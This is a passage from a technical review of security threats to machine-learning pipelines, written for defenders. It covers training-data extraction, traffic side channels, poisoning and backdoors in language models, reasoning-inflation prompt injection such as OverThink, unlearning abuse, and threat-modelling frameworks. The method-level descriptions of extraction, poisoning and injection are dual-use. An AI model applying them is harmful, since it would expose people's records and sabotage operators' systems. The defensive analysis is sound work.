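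To measure this, researchers plant a secret in the training data and see how soon an attacker would guess it. The attacker ranks every possible value from most to least likely, and the researchers calculate

*exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)*

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so its exposure ranges from 0 to about 20 bits.

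Tramèr and colleagues planted such codes in Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. When the attacker ranked the codes only by the probability the model assigned them, the average exposure was 3.1 bits, because a model assigns 123456 a high probability whether or not that code was in its training data. When the attacker also compared the model with shadow models trained without the codes, exposure rose to 7.4 bits.

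An attacker who extracts training text from a model gets only what the model happened to memorize, and may be unable to tell a real telephone number from an invented one. Copying the dataset itself avoids both problems, because the thief can choose which records to read and knows that they are exact. But extraction still works after the developer has deleted the dataset.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

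An observer on the network between a user and a model can't normally read the conversation, because both sides encrypt it, but they can still see how long each message is and when it was sent. In the Intel scheme, this counts as monitoring the model, since the observer can tell that somebody is using it and how often.

An eavesdropper may learn something about a chatbot's answer even when it is encrypted, because chatbots usually send answers piece by piece as the model produces them. If each word travels separately, the size of each packet hints at the length of the word, such as three characters for "Yes" or thirteen for "Unfortunately". Over a long answer, these lengths and the pauses between packets provide many clues. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets could reveal whether a conversation was about a particular topic. Several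 providers, including OpenAI, responded by adding random text to each piece to disguise its length.

Padding of this kind doesn't hide the pauses. A provider can hide more by sending several words at once, but the answer then reaches the user in bursts. Like the attacker with the list of names, the observer will also get mostly false alarms if the topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the chosen topic and the test wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 100 unrelated conversations for every one it correctly identifies.

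This observer puts the user's inputs and the model's outputs at risk but learns nothing about the weights. Monitoring becomes indirect inspection once the observer can guess the topic of those inputs and outputs.

Observers can learn still more if they can also add text. Tramèr and colleagues mention an older attack on websites that compress pages before encrypting them. Compression shortens repeated text, so if an attacker can insert a guess into the same page as a secret, the encrypted page is shorter when the guess is right. The attacker can therefore discover the secret by adding text and measuring lengths, without being able to read the page or change the secret.

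### Adding data to expose other people's records

*Truth Serum* applies the same idea to training data. The attacker adds some records, *A*, to a dataset that may or may not contain a target record, *z*. The company trains on one of two datasets:

*D ∪ A or D ∪ A ∪ {z}*

The attacker then queries the finished model and has to say which dataset it was trained on. *Property Inference from Poisoning*, an earlier paper by Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, used added data to learn overall statistics of a training set, whereas *Truth Serum* is about individual records.

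The attacker needs to make the target's own presence in the training data affect the model as much as possible. Adding many copies of the target fails, because the model would then memorize it whether or not it was already in the data, and the attacker could no longer tell the two cases apart.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels a picture by majority vote among, say, the three most similar pictures in its training data. To find out whether a certain photograph of a dog was already in that data, the attacker adds one copy labelled "dog", one copy labelled "cat", and a very slightly altered copy labelled "cat". The attacker then has the classifier label the photograph.

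| Is the photograph in the company's data? | Three closest pictures | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company's "dog", the attacker's exact "dog" and exact "cat" | Dog |
| No | The attacker's exact "dog", exact "cat" and altered "cat" | Cat |

The answer reveals with certainty whether the photograph was there, as long as the company has no other picture that is almost identical.

A similar method works on neural networks, although they don't work by voting. The attacker adds copies of the target to the training data, all with the same wrong label, which makes a typical picture an outlier. With 16 such copies of the ship picture, models that had also trained on the correctly labelled original gave the right label a confidence of 0.4% to 28.5%, while the others gave it 0% to 2.4%, so the two ranges now barely overlap.

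Adding eight copies per target raised the share of training pictures the attack found from 7% to 59%, at the same 0.1% error rate. When the attack found half of the training pictures, it now wrongly flagged 0.05% of the other pictures, down from 24%. In the example with a million names, the attacker would get about 500 wrong names along with the 500 right ones, instead of 240,000. The added copies helped most with the pictures that had been hardest to find. For the hardest 5%, four added copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%.

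The added data can also replace heavy computation. With 16 added copies per target, the low-compute test with one threshold found 43% of the training pictures at the 0.1% error rate, up from 0.1% without them. This affects the dispute about large language models, since an attacker whose test fails on a clean model because he lacks the computing power to train shadow models might succeed by planting a few records. But the experiment used picture classifiers, and the attacker had to know the target picture or one very like it.

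For the six-digit codes, adding 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230, about a fortieth. This attack also required the attacker to choose the text immediately before the secret, which might be possible for someone who designs the form that users fill in. When the attacker could only add sentences, and knew the preceding text without controlling it, average exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which cuts the number of guesses to between a third and a quarter.

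Tramèr and colleagues also tested a case that resembles two hospitals training a model jointly, each with half the data. When one gave all its records the same label, the share of the other's records that it could identify rose from 9% to 16%, at the 0.1% error rate. Deng and colleagues suggested using cryptography in joint projects to keep each party's records hidden from the other throughout training. That would not prevent this attack, because the dishonest hospital follows the procedure exactly and learns from the finished model.

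### Secrets the attacker has never seen

In these experiments, the attacker knew the target picture or the text around the secret code. *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, from June 2026, goes further towards recovering a value the attacker doesn't know, such as a social security number, from a model that doesn't output probabilities. The attacker knows the record's wording, including the person's name, and later asks the model to complete it.

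Suppose the company's data contains a sentence that gives Alice's number. The attacker adds about 100 decoys, which are copies of the sentence with random numbers in place of the real one, and arranges for training to make the model worse at predicting them. The company's own training makes the model better at predicting the real number. In the simplest version, the attacker can change what the training software tries to minimise:

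*total = loss on the real records − α × loss on the decoys*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a record, and α sets the strength of the attack. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the decoys and lowers it on everything else. A model that learned that any nine-digit number could follow the sentence would predict the decoys well, which training penalizes. To predict the real record well and the decoys badly, the model has to memorize the real number.

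An outsider can't change the training software, so in the data-only version the attacker uses a surrogate model of the same architecture to choose a short string of tokens to put before each decoy. Ordinary training on the altered decoys then changes the weights roughly as the minus sign would have. In a third version, the attacker is one of ten participants in federated learning and submits updates to a model that another participant trains on the secrets.

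The researchers planted 100 secrets and tested nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted how many secrets each model would produce with a probability of more than 10%, and how many with a probability of more than 50%. A secret above the 10% threshold has at least a 65% chance of appearing in ten attempts.

| What the attacker controls | Over 10%, no attack | Over 10%, after attack | Over 50%, after attack |
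|---|---|---|---|
| The training objective | 0–15% of secrets | 100% | 99–100% |
| One of ten participants in federated learning | 0–23% | 97–100% | 83–100% |
| Added records only | 0–15% | 92–100% | 54–100% |

The ranges cover the nine models. In the last row, the share of secrets extracted at the higher threshold was 54% to 76% for the six smaller models and 98% to 100% for the three Llama models. The paper's text gives the data-only result as up to 86%, which doesn't match its table. The attack also worked on three models that read images of medical forms.

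Adding more poison did not always help. For one secret in GPT-2 Small, the data-only attack raised the probability from 0.3% to 44% with 100 decoys. With 50 decoys the probability reached only 9%, and with 500 or 1,000 the attack was weaker than with 100. The researchers found that success depends on the ratio between the model's loss on the secret and its loss on similar numbers, and too many decoys push that ratio out of the range that works. An attacker who doesn't know how much real data the company has could easily use too many decoys or too few.

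Other features of the experiments probably make the attack look easier than it would be against a large commercial model. Each model went through the training data 20 times, and repetition encourages memorization. The experiments also used a large number of decoys, 10,000 for 100 secrets, and a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. The paper claims to defeat differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect a model. But the secret ranked first among the candidates only in runs where that limit was set to infinity, which effectively removes it.

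Even so, the results come much closer to reading than *Truth Serum*'s did, because the attacker obtains a number they did not have before.

### Why separate checks miss this

When a company retrains its chatbot on users' conversations, one user may be able to extract another's secret, even if only a few employees can read the conversations and users can add their own but can't alter anyone else's. Separate checks of who can read the conversations and who can alter them can both be accurate and still miss this risk.

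Testing the model might not alert them either. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a reviewer checking for damage from bad data would find little. A reviewer checking for leaks might test the current model, before anyone has added decoys to the data for the next one. Tramèr and colleagues warn that tests based on typical records underestimate the risk, because a few added records can make a typical record as exposed as an unusual one.

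The Intel grid has the same gap. It lists a contributor as able to indirectly inspect only their own data. This is correct only if the contributor can't also query the trained model, and nearly every user of a public chatbot can. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do say that attackers can use one capability to obtain another, but the grid considers each capability separately, so it can't show what two make possible together.

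A defender can fill the gap by writing such attacks down as rules. In this case, the rule is that an attacker who can contribute to a dataset and use the model trained on it can indirectly inspect other people's records. The defender adds this capability to *C(dataset)*, the set of capabilities the attacker has over the dataset, and goes through the rules again, because the new capability may meet the conditions of another rule. For instance, if an exposed record is an employee's password, the attacker may be able to log in and read the whole dataset.

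## Withholding, slowing and deleting

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use one term, "withhold", for every attack on availability, whether the attacker blocks access to an asset or deletes it.

A company could lose the benefit of its chatbot in other ways, even while the service still responds. An attacker might make every answer slower and more expensive, or so bad that nobody wants it. The attacker might also get chosen records removed from the training data for the next version.

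*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST classification discussed earlier, defines availability attacks more broadly, as attacks that disrupt "timely and reliable access" to a service. This definition covers delays and useless output as well as blocking, and the classification has a separate entry for slowdown attacks. But it doesn't list removing examples as a form of control over training data.

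### Raising the cost of an answer

A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. Some chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero, and the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes inputs that leave fewer zeros to skip. *Sponge Examples* (2020) reports that sponge inputs often increased language models' running time and energy use by a factor of 30, but had a weaker effect on image models. One 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's translation service from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

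When a model reasons before answering, an attacker can also inflate its reasoning. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls a web page or file that an application passes to its model, and who adds a long puzzle to it. The model works through the puzzle in its reasoning, which users usually don't see, and then answers the user's question normally. The table gives some of the results, including tests of coding agents from a later revision.

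| Target | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Correct, normal | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, questions about a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5, questions about a short passage | 150 | 2,940 | 100% | 99% |
| o1, general factual questions | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| OpenCode, a coding agent | 722 | 9,175 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 225 | 622 | 100% | 100% |

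At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, the reasoning for a million of the short-passage questions would cost about $29,400 under attack instead of $1,500. Many applications charge users a flat fee or nothing, so the operator would pay the difference.

The hardest puzzles did not make the models use the most tokens. The models used 21,080 tokens on average for Sudoku, but 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps they can check. Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. On the factual questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 tokens, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610.

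The Intel scheme classes this attacker as contributing to the model's input, but has no good term for the result. Nobody has lost access to the model, and "influence" over the output is a poor description when the output stays the same.

An attacker can also slow a model by tampering with its weights. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) interfered with training so that the finished model was slow on every input. The attacker needed to control only a few of the model's updates, as a participant in federated learning might. The attack could remove nearly all the benefit of accelerator chips.

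### Reachable but useless

An attacker can make a model useless without blocking access to it. In an early attack on spam filters, described by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail, which gives its owner a reason to turn it off. Attackers can do something similar to a chatbot through a page it retrieves, for instance by telling it not to use its search tool.

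Software that checks only whether the service responds would report no fault in either case. Parker would call this a loss of utility. The Intel scheme can already describe this loss as influence over the weights or outputs, so the loss needs a new term less than slowing does.

A company's own response to a slowdown can also cause this kind of failure. In one version of their attack, Kumar and colleagues mixed the puzzle in with the facts the model needed. Filtering the page with another model removed the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30%.

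### How true records can mislead by their absence

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) observes that an attacker who hasn't breached a company's database can normally only add data. However, several ordinary procedures let people withhold or remove data without a breach. A website owner can opt out of future collection by telling crawlers to stay away, and a copyright holder can demand that a company take down an existing copy of a work. European data-protection law also lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data, and such a request may extend to a model that has already trained on it.

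Suppose a bank predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan by looking at the five past loans closest in size and taking a majority vote. Someone applies for $20,000, and the bank's closest records are these:

| Past loan | Difference from $20,000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | Repaid |
| $21,000 | $1,000 | Repaid |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | Defaulted |
| $23,000 | $3,000 | Repaid |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | Defaulted |
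| $25,000 | $5,000 | Defaulted |

Of the five closest loans, three were repaid and two defaulted, so the bank approves the application. If the borrower who repaid $21,000 has their record erased, the $25,000 loan, which defaulted, replaces it among the closest five. Three of the five are now defaults, so the bank refuses. Every remaining record is true, and predictions for loans of very different sizes haven't changed.

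*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of deletion on larger problems. The attack removed 20 of the 400 handwritten digits in a training set to make a classifier misread one chosen digit. This worked every time against a small neural network when the attacker knew its design, and overall accuracy hardly changed. An attacker who didn't know the design succeeded 45% of the time. Against larger networks trained on 2,500 photographs, the success rate was 14% to 25%.

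This attacker could read every record and delete any of them, whereas a person who makes an erasure request can usually remove only their own. A publisher or photo agency might own enough of the relevant records to carry out the attack, and a false copyright claim might remove someone else's. Barash and colleagues point out that cleaning the data can't stop the attack because there are no bad records to find, although a company that knows how many records it should have may notice that some are missing.

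Deletion is more powerful when combined with insertion. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats inserting, deleting and modifying records as separate powers, but notes that deleting *k* records and inserting *k* new ones has the same effect as modifying *k*. An outsider who can publish pages and get other people's pages removed can therefore replace records without write access to the dataset.

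### Abusing requests to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The exact method is to retrain without them, which takes too much computation for most large models. A common approximation, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the records to be removed.

The approximation relies on the requester to supply genuine training records. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, use a simple model to explain what can go wrong if the requester doesn't. Each record *xᵢ* is a list of numbers with a label *yᵢ* of 1 or −1, and training adds them up:

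*h = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ*

The model labels a new record by whether it points in roughly the same direction as *h* or the opposite one. To forget a record, the company subtracts *yᵢxᵢ*, which gives exactly the model it would have had without that record. Now suppose an attacker requests the removal of *m* records but adds *εyᵢu* to each one, where *u* is *h* scaled to a length of 1 and *ε* is small. Since *yᵢ²* is 1, the company is left with

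*h − (y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ) − mεu*

The alterations are individually small, but they all push against *h*, so they accumulate. If each record has a length of about 1, *h* has a length of about √*n*, and roughly √*n*/*ε* requests are enough to make the model mislabel every record it was supposed to keep. With 10,000 records and an *ε* of 0.1, that is about 1,000 requests, ignoring a constant. (The proof also requires each record to contain far more numbers than there are records.)

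Real image classifiers were more fragile than this. Huang and colleagues submitted requests to forget 10 to 100 pictures that they had altered too slightly for people to notice. When they had full access to the model, accuracy on new pictures fell to as low as 3.6% for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for ImageNet. When they could only query the model, accuracy on ImageNet fell by up to 86 percentage points. Their query-only results for CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. The summary gives a final accuracy of 8.5%, but the largest drop in the detailed results is only 38 points.

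The attacker used the forgetting procedure to influence the model's weights by submitting altered pictures that had never been in the dataset, so these requests removed nothing from it. A company can prevent this by forgetting the stored picture closest to the submitted one instead. The attacker can then choose only which genuine records to remove.

That choice still mattered when the company used gradient ascent. Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random selections of ten genuine CIFAR-10 pictures for deletion. The worst selection gave the model an error rate of 30.9% on the remaining training pictures, compared with 3.8% for a normal one. When they retrained from scratch instead, the choice of pictures had only a small effect. Most of the damage in these experiments therefore came from gradient ascent rather than the loss of the records. Barash and colleagues' attack would still work after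 exact retraining, though, because it targets a single prediction rather than overall accuracy.

Requests for language models to forget data raise similar problems. *FIT to Forget* (2026) considers an attacker who sends a rapid stream of requests, each forcing another update, until the model has lost far more than anyone asked it to forget. If each update reduced the model's performance by 3%, 20 updates would reduce it by about 45%, according to an illustration in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025). *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes requests that damage a model's knowledge of a person or organisation without naming them, so reading the requests may not reveal the target. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that honest requests can also degrade a model when they don't match what it has memorised, so damage doesn't prove that there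 was an attack.

An attacker who contributed training data earlier can also use a deletion request to activate poisoned data. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes attackers who plant poisoned records together with others that cancel their effect, so the model passes its tests. Later the attackers ask the company to forget the cancelling records, which really are theirs, and the poison takes effect.

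### The record and the dataset

Whether a deleted record is a loss of availability or a breach of integrity depends on which asset the defender means. If the asset is the $21,000 loan record, the deletion is a loss of availability, because the bank can no longer use the record but nobody has altered its contents. If the asset is the dataset, the bank can still open it, but its contents have changed. The deletion is then a limited change to the dataset and influence on any model the bank later trains on it.

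An attacker can also shape a dataset by preventing data from being collected. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues classify disabling a camera as an attack on availability, which is correct for the pictures that are lost. But an attacker who disables the camera only at night also keeps night scenes out of the dataset.

Their rule is that a capability over a component usually becomes a weaker one over the whole asset. This case is an exception, because withholding part of the dataset amounts to limited change over the whole. Of the nine capabilities, they rank limited change third from the top and withholding second from the bottom. A defender who recorded only "withhold" for the dataset would wrongly rule out Barash and colleagues' attack, which requires limited change. Recording "limited change, deletions only" avoids this mistake. It also avoids assuming that the attacker can read or add records,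 as the Intel grid otherwise would.

### Whether one category is enough

One argument for keeping availability as a single category is that defenders often don't need to know how they lost an asset. If the only server with the weights stops responding, the company loads a backup on another machine, whether an intruder deleted the file, encrypted it for ransom or flooded the server with traffic. Slowing can also have the same effect as blocking. If an application times out after 30 seconds, an attack that delays a two-second answer to 40 seconds has blocked it. Dividing availability also adds work, because an analyst must consider each extra term for every asset in the system.

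The argument fails where the response differs.

| Power | What the company notices | What restores the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking access | The asset is unreachable | Another copy or another route to it |
| Raising cost or delay | Correct answers but higher bills or longer waits | Removing the costly input or limiting the work per answer; if the weights cause the delay, an earlier version |
| Making it useless | Bad answers from a service that responds normally | Removing the input that spoils the answers, or an earlier version of the weights |
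| Removing chosen records | Possibly nothing | Restoring the records and retraining |

Adding servers helps against a flood of traffic, but in a slowdown attack it means the company pays for more wasted reasoning. Suspending the heaviest users works against an attacker who directly sends prompts that trigger long reasoning, as in *ReasoningBomb* (2026). But in Kumar and colleagues' attack, the heaviest users may be honest customers whose questions led the model to the attacker's page.

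It seems reasonable to keep "withhold" for blocking and add one term, "slow", for raising cost or delay. Defenders can describe the other two powers with existing terms, as long as they apply them to the right asset. For deletion, they also need to note who asked for it. If an intruder erased the $21,000 loan record, the bank can restore it from a backup, but if the borrower had a legal right to have it erased, the bank has to leave it out and accept or correct the effect on its predictions.

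## Mapping an attacker's capabilities across a pipeline

A defender can list each attacker's capabilities over every asset in a pipeline, then check which attacks those capabilities allow. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do this with two lists. The first, the attacker footprint, gives the capabilities an attacker could have over each asset. The second, the knowledge base, gives the minimum capabilities each known attack requires. An attack is in scope if the footprint meets all of its requirements.

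Because the footprint depends only on the system and the knowledge base only on the attacks, the defender can update them separately. When researchers publish a new attack, the defender adds it to the knowledge base and compares the lists again, without re-examining the system. When the system changes, the defender revises the footprint but keeps the knowledge base. The same knowledge base also works for the company's other products.

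### The footprint of a support chatbot

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. It downloads an openly published language model and fine-tunes it on a training set of past support answers, after ten labelling contractors have checked the set and marked unsuitable answers for removal. Customers log in to use the chatbot and can rate its answers. Every Sunday, the company retrains the model on the week's 5,000 or so highly rated conversations. Before that, the same contractors check 500 conversations each and mark unsuitable ones for removal. The chatbot and its weekly retraining run on a rented server whose GPU other tenants also use.

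The defender first lists the assets at each stage, because what attackers can do to an asset may differ between stages. Training software has to write to the weights, for example, while the software that answers customers only needs to read them. Once the chatbot is running, the original training set remains on the server only as traces in the weights.

For each asset, the defender then goes through the known weaknesses and records what each would let a particular attacker do. Specialists can divide this work without understanding each other's part of it. For example, a hardware engineer can report that a tenant could briefly alter the weights in memory, and a machine-learning specialist can identify which attacks on AI this makes possible.

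The table covers four attackers and four assets. "Pipeline configuration" means the filter rules, marking instructions and training settings. The table adds "use" (running the model without reading it) and "slow" to the nine Intel capabilities.

| Attacker | Weights | Training set | Retraining set | Pipeline configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user (a customer) | Use; indirectly inspect, from answers; influence, through retraining | Indirectly inspect, from answers | Contribute; indirectly inspect other customers' conversations | Influence, because engineers adjust settings in response to ratings |
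| Labelling contractor | Influence, through both datasets | Partially inspect; limited change, to marks only | Partially inspect; limited change, to marks on 500 conversations a week | Partially inspect, from the marking instructions |
| Tenant on the same hardware | Limited change, by flipping bits in memory; monitor; slow | None | Monitor, by noticing when retraining runs | Indirectly inspect, from timing |
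| Publisher of the downloaded model | Inspect and arbitrarily change the original version; influence later ones | None | Influence, because the model writes half of every conversation | Influence, through recommended settings |

The customer can indirectly inspect other people's conversations because they can both add records to the training set and query the model trained on it. The publisher can influence the retraining set without any access to the company's systems because it shapes the model and therefore the model's answers, which the company trains on.

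Small design decisions can change an entry. If the company's collection software works on a copy of each conversation, an intruder in that software can alter what the model learns next Sunday but not the answer a customer receives today. The intruder can read the conversation whether the software works on a copy or the original.

### Assumptions about the downloaded model

The company can't examine how the publisher made the model, so it has to base the publisher's row on assumptions. A pessimist could assume that an attacker had full control of the model before the company downloaded it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let the defender assume that the attacker had less control, as long as the defender writes down why. The reason might be a record of the model's origin and handling, widespread use and study of the model, or the publisher's reputation. They would trust a large AI company more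 than an anonymous account, for instance. Other teams that use the same model can adopt these assumptions if the reasons still hold.

Some of these reasons are weak evidence against a backdoor. Wide use tends to expose ordinary faults, but a backdoor appears only when somebody enters the trigger, so millions of satisfied users may never notice it. A good reputation is evidence of the publisher's intentions, but an honest publisher that trained on the public web may have passed on a backdoor from an outsider's page. The defender therefore needs separate assumptions about the publisher and the people whose data it used.

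### The requirements of a backdoor

To record a backdoor in the knowledge base, the defender compares the known ways of planting one. The four ways of poisoning the advertisement classifier's training data also apply to the chatbot.

| Method | Access the attacker would need | Capability | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a public dataset | Control of a dataset that the company decides to train on | Limited change | As long as the company uses that dataset |
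| Alter data during collection or in storage | A foothold in the company's systems | Limited change | Until the company restores an earlier copy |
| Alter data just before training uses it | Control of the software that prepares each batch | Arbitrary change | One training run |
| Submit new data | A customer account | Contribute | As long as the company keeps the conversation |

As with the advertisement classifier, contributing is the weakest capability that is enough, and showing the trigger to the finished model takes limited change to its inputs. The entry for a backdoor is therefore

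*m(training data) = contribute*

*m(inputs) = limited change*

The defender also records the effect, which is influence over the outputs, but only when an input contains the trigger.

The second requirement depends on what the attacker wants. The advertiser had to add the trigger to the forbidden advertisements, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor responded to a company's name in a file path, which the victims might type themselves. If the trigger is a phrase that other customers already use, the attacker doesn't need access to inputs. A defender who applied both requirements to every backdoor would wrongly rule out as an attacker a former customer who can no longer log in but whose old conversations the company still uses for retraining.

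### Matching the two lists

An ordinary security audit would list who has permission to read or write each asset. The customer, the tenant and the publisher have no such permission for any of the four assets, so the auditor would look closely only at the contractor. The company's own software writes the conversations into the retraining set, and it has permission to do so.

The finer map shows that the customer, whom the audit would have passed, has the capabilities needed for a backdoor attack. The customer can contribute to the retraining set, which meets the first requirement. They can also write anything in a prompt, which meets the second, because being able to change their own inputs arbitrarily includes being able to make limited changes.

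This may still be difficult, because the customer doesn't write the chatbot's half of the conversation. They would have to get the chatbot to give the answer they want it to learn, rate that answer highly, and hope that no contractor removes it. They would probably have to do this many times, since Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German.

The contractor meets the first requirement only under the grid's assumption that limited change includes contributing. The contractor also has no customer account, so they can't enter a trigger.

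The tenant can't add anything to the retraining set, so this entry rules the tenant out. But the tenant might still plant a backdoor by flipping a bit in the weights. For that attack, the tenant must know the weights and be able to make limited changes to both the weights in memory and the inputs. The tenant can download the original model but not the version the company retrained last Sunday, so it is unclear whether the tenant knows enough. The publisher could also put a backdoor in the model before the company downloads it. A knowledge base needs a separate entry for each of these routes, or the defender will overlook the tenant and the publisher.

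A successful attack can also extend the footprint. If the customer's backdoor changes the answers that other customers receive, and those customers rate the answers highly, the customer gains influence over other people's records in the retraining set. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' procedure, the defender goes through the attacks once and doesn't add their effects to the footprint. To find chains of attacks, the defender has to add each effect and repeat the comparison until the footprint stops growing.

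### Starting from a list of attacks

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups attackers' methods by their purpose, from reconnaissance to final impact. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early stages include searching for the victim's published research and acquiring attack software. A defender using ATLAS starts with an attack and asks how somebody could carry out each step against the chatbot.

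This approach could also lead the defender to the customer, since an analyst considering data poisoning would look for ways into the retraining set and might well think of the rating button. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object mainly to the work of going through the pipeline again for each new attack. If researchers published thirty attacks in a year, the defender would have to examine the chatbot thirty times. The Intel method still requires somebody to work out what each attack needs, but one person can do that for every product. Tracing an attack's steps through the publisher's systems also requires being able to see those systems, whereas the Intel method needs only an assumption about the model they produce.

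Neither approach includes attacks that nobody has recorded. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public record of harms involving AI) and 55 from research papers. They report that some were missing from ATLAS, including attacks that copy commercial language models through their APIs. A knowledge base that relied on ATLAS would have the same gaps. But a defender who uses a footprint may notice a worrying capability before anyone publishes an attack that uses it.

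ATLAS covers preparations that a footprint leaves out. For example, the customer has to find out that the company retrains on rated conversations. A company blog post saying so would make the attack easier without changing the customer's entries in the table. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

### Scoring the risk

A footprint shows which attacks are possible but not which to deal with first. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, rank attacks by giving each a score from 0 to 10. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one kind of attacker, and software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments. For an attack that doesn't involve physical objects, the score is

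*10 × feasibility × success rate × impact*

where each of the last three runs from 0 to 1. (The printed formula for impact would lower the score as the harm increased, which contradicts the paper's own explanation, so it probably contains a mistake.)

To calculate feasibility, the software first multiplies the scores for the conditions that an attack depends on, such as how easily the attacker can compromise the training data. If every condition scored 0.8, an attack with five conditions would get 0.33 and one with ten would get 0.11. Poisoning depends on more conditions than sending misleading inputs to a finished model does, so it tends to rank lower. The software then takes logarithms, which reduces the gap, and rescales the results so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. Because the easiest attack gets 1 even in a very well-defended system, it is risky to compare feasibility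 scores between systems.

In one of the six test cases, which resembles the chatbot, an online shop uses a model to rank product reviews, and the attacker can submit reviews by posing as a buyer. The five highest-scoring attacks were two ways of misleading the model (5.98 and 5.59), two ways of slowing it (2.85 and 2.74) and one way of copying it (2.68). None involved poisoning. Shapira and colleagues kept the owner's answers confidential, so a reader can't tell whether submitted reviews rarely reach the training data or whether poisoning scored lower because of its many conditions.

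The questionnaire also has only one question about compromising training data, which covers both injecting and altering data. It has a separate question about whether the attacker knows the dataset. An owner could therefore record that a contributor can't see the data, but not that they can't alter existing records.

Three experts gave FRAME's rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six systems. They scored rankings they were shown, though, and might have produced different ones themselves. The success rates are also uncertain, because a language model extracted them from research papers and the researchers gave a sample of 50 records an average accuracy score of 0.8.

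Even so, it seems sensible to combine the two methods, using a footprint to identify the possible attacks and scores to decide which to examine first. The defender can postpone work on an attack with a low score but should not rule it out.

### How well the Intel method works

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report no controlled comparison between their method and ATLAS or any other. They have written software that matches attacks to footprints, but give no test results for it. Two analysts working separately on the same system might produce different footprints, because the same flipped bit can count as limited change or as influence, so a test of whether analysts agree would be particularly useful.

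The researchers rarely use their finer terms in their case studies. For the system that answers employees' questions from company documents, their summary table lists only read, write, execute and contribute. They also describe contributing to that system's database as adding entries without modifying existing ones, but leave out the condition that the attacker can't read the database.

The other case study concerns an AI agent that writes programs. The attacker publishes a malicious software package with the same name as one of the company's internal packages, then prompts the agent to use that name without specifying the company's private source. The researchers list write access to the project's configuration file among the attack's requirements, but in their account the attacker only writes a prompt and the agent edits the file. On their scale, this is influence over the file rather than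 write access. A defender who took the listed requirement literally would wrongly conclude that this attacker could not carry out the attack.

These slips suggest that analysts easily return to reading and writing under pressure to fill in a table, though they don't count against the idea of matching capabilities to requirements. They also show how much the results depend on the entries in the knowledge base, because one requirement that is too strong will hide the same attack in every product a company checks.

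### Attackers who cooperate

The chatbot table has a separate row for each attacker. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also recommend distinguishing attackers, but their written procedure puts all the capabilities in one list without recording which attacker has each one. Matching attacks against that list means assuming that all the attackers cooperate.

This is a useful first check. If an attack is impossible for the customer, contractor, tenant and publisher together, it is impossible for any of them alone or in smaller groups, so the defender doesn't have to examine all 15 combinations. If the attack is possible for all four together, the defender can look for the smallest group that could carry it out.

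For example, a customer might bribe one of the ten contractors to approve poisoned conversations. Suppose the customer submits 500 of them and honest contractors remove 90% of those they review, so about 50 would get through without the bribe. If the bribed contractor receives 50 and approves them all, about 45 of the other 450 also get through, for a total of about 95. The customer could already contribute to the retraining set, so the bribe doesn't change their strongest capability over it, but it nearly doubles the amount of poison that reaches the model.

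Cooperation can also make new attacks possible. Duddu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, one attacker tampers with training to help another who will query the finished model. The publisher of the chatbot's model might alter it so that it memorises fine-tuning data more readily, and a customer might then extract other people's conversations. The publisher can't extract them without an account, and the customer might extract very little from an untampered model. Several of the papers that Duddu and colleagues surveyed demonstrate such privacy attacks with tampered pre-trained models.

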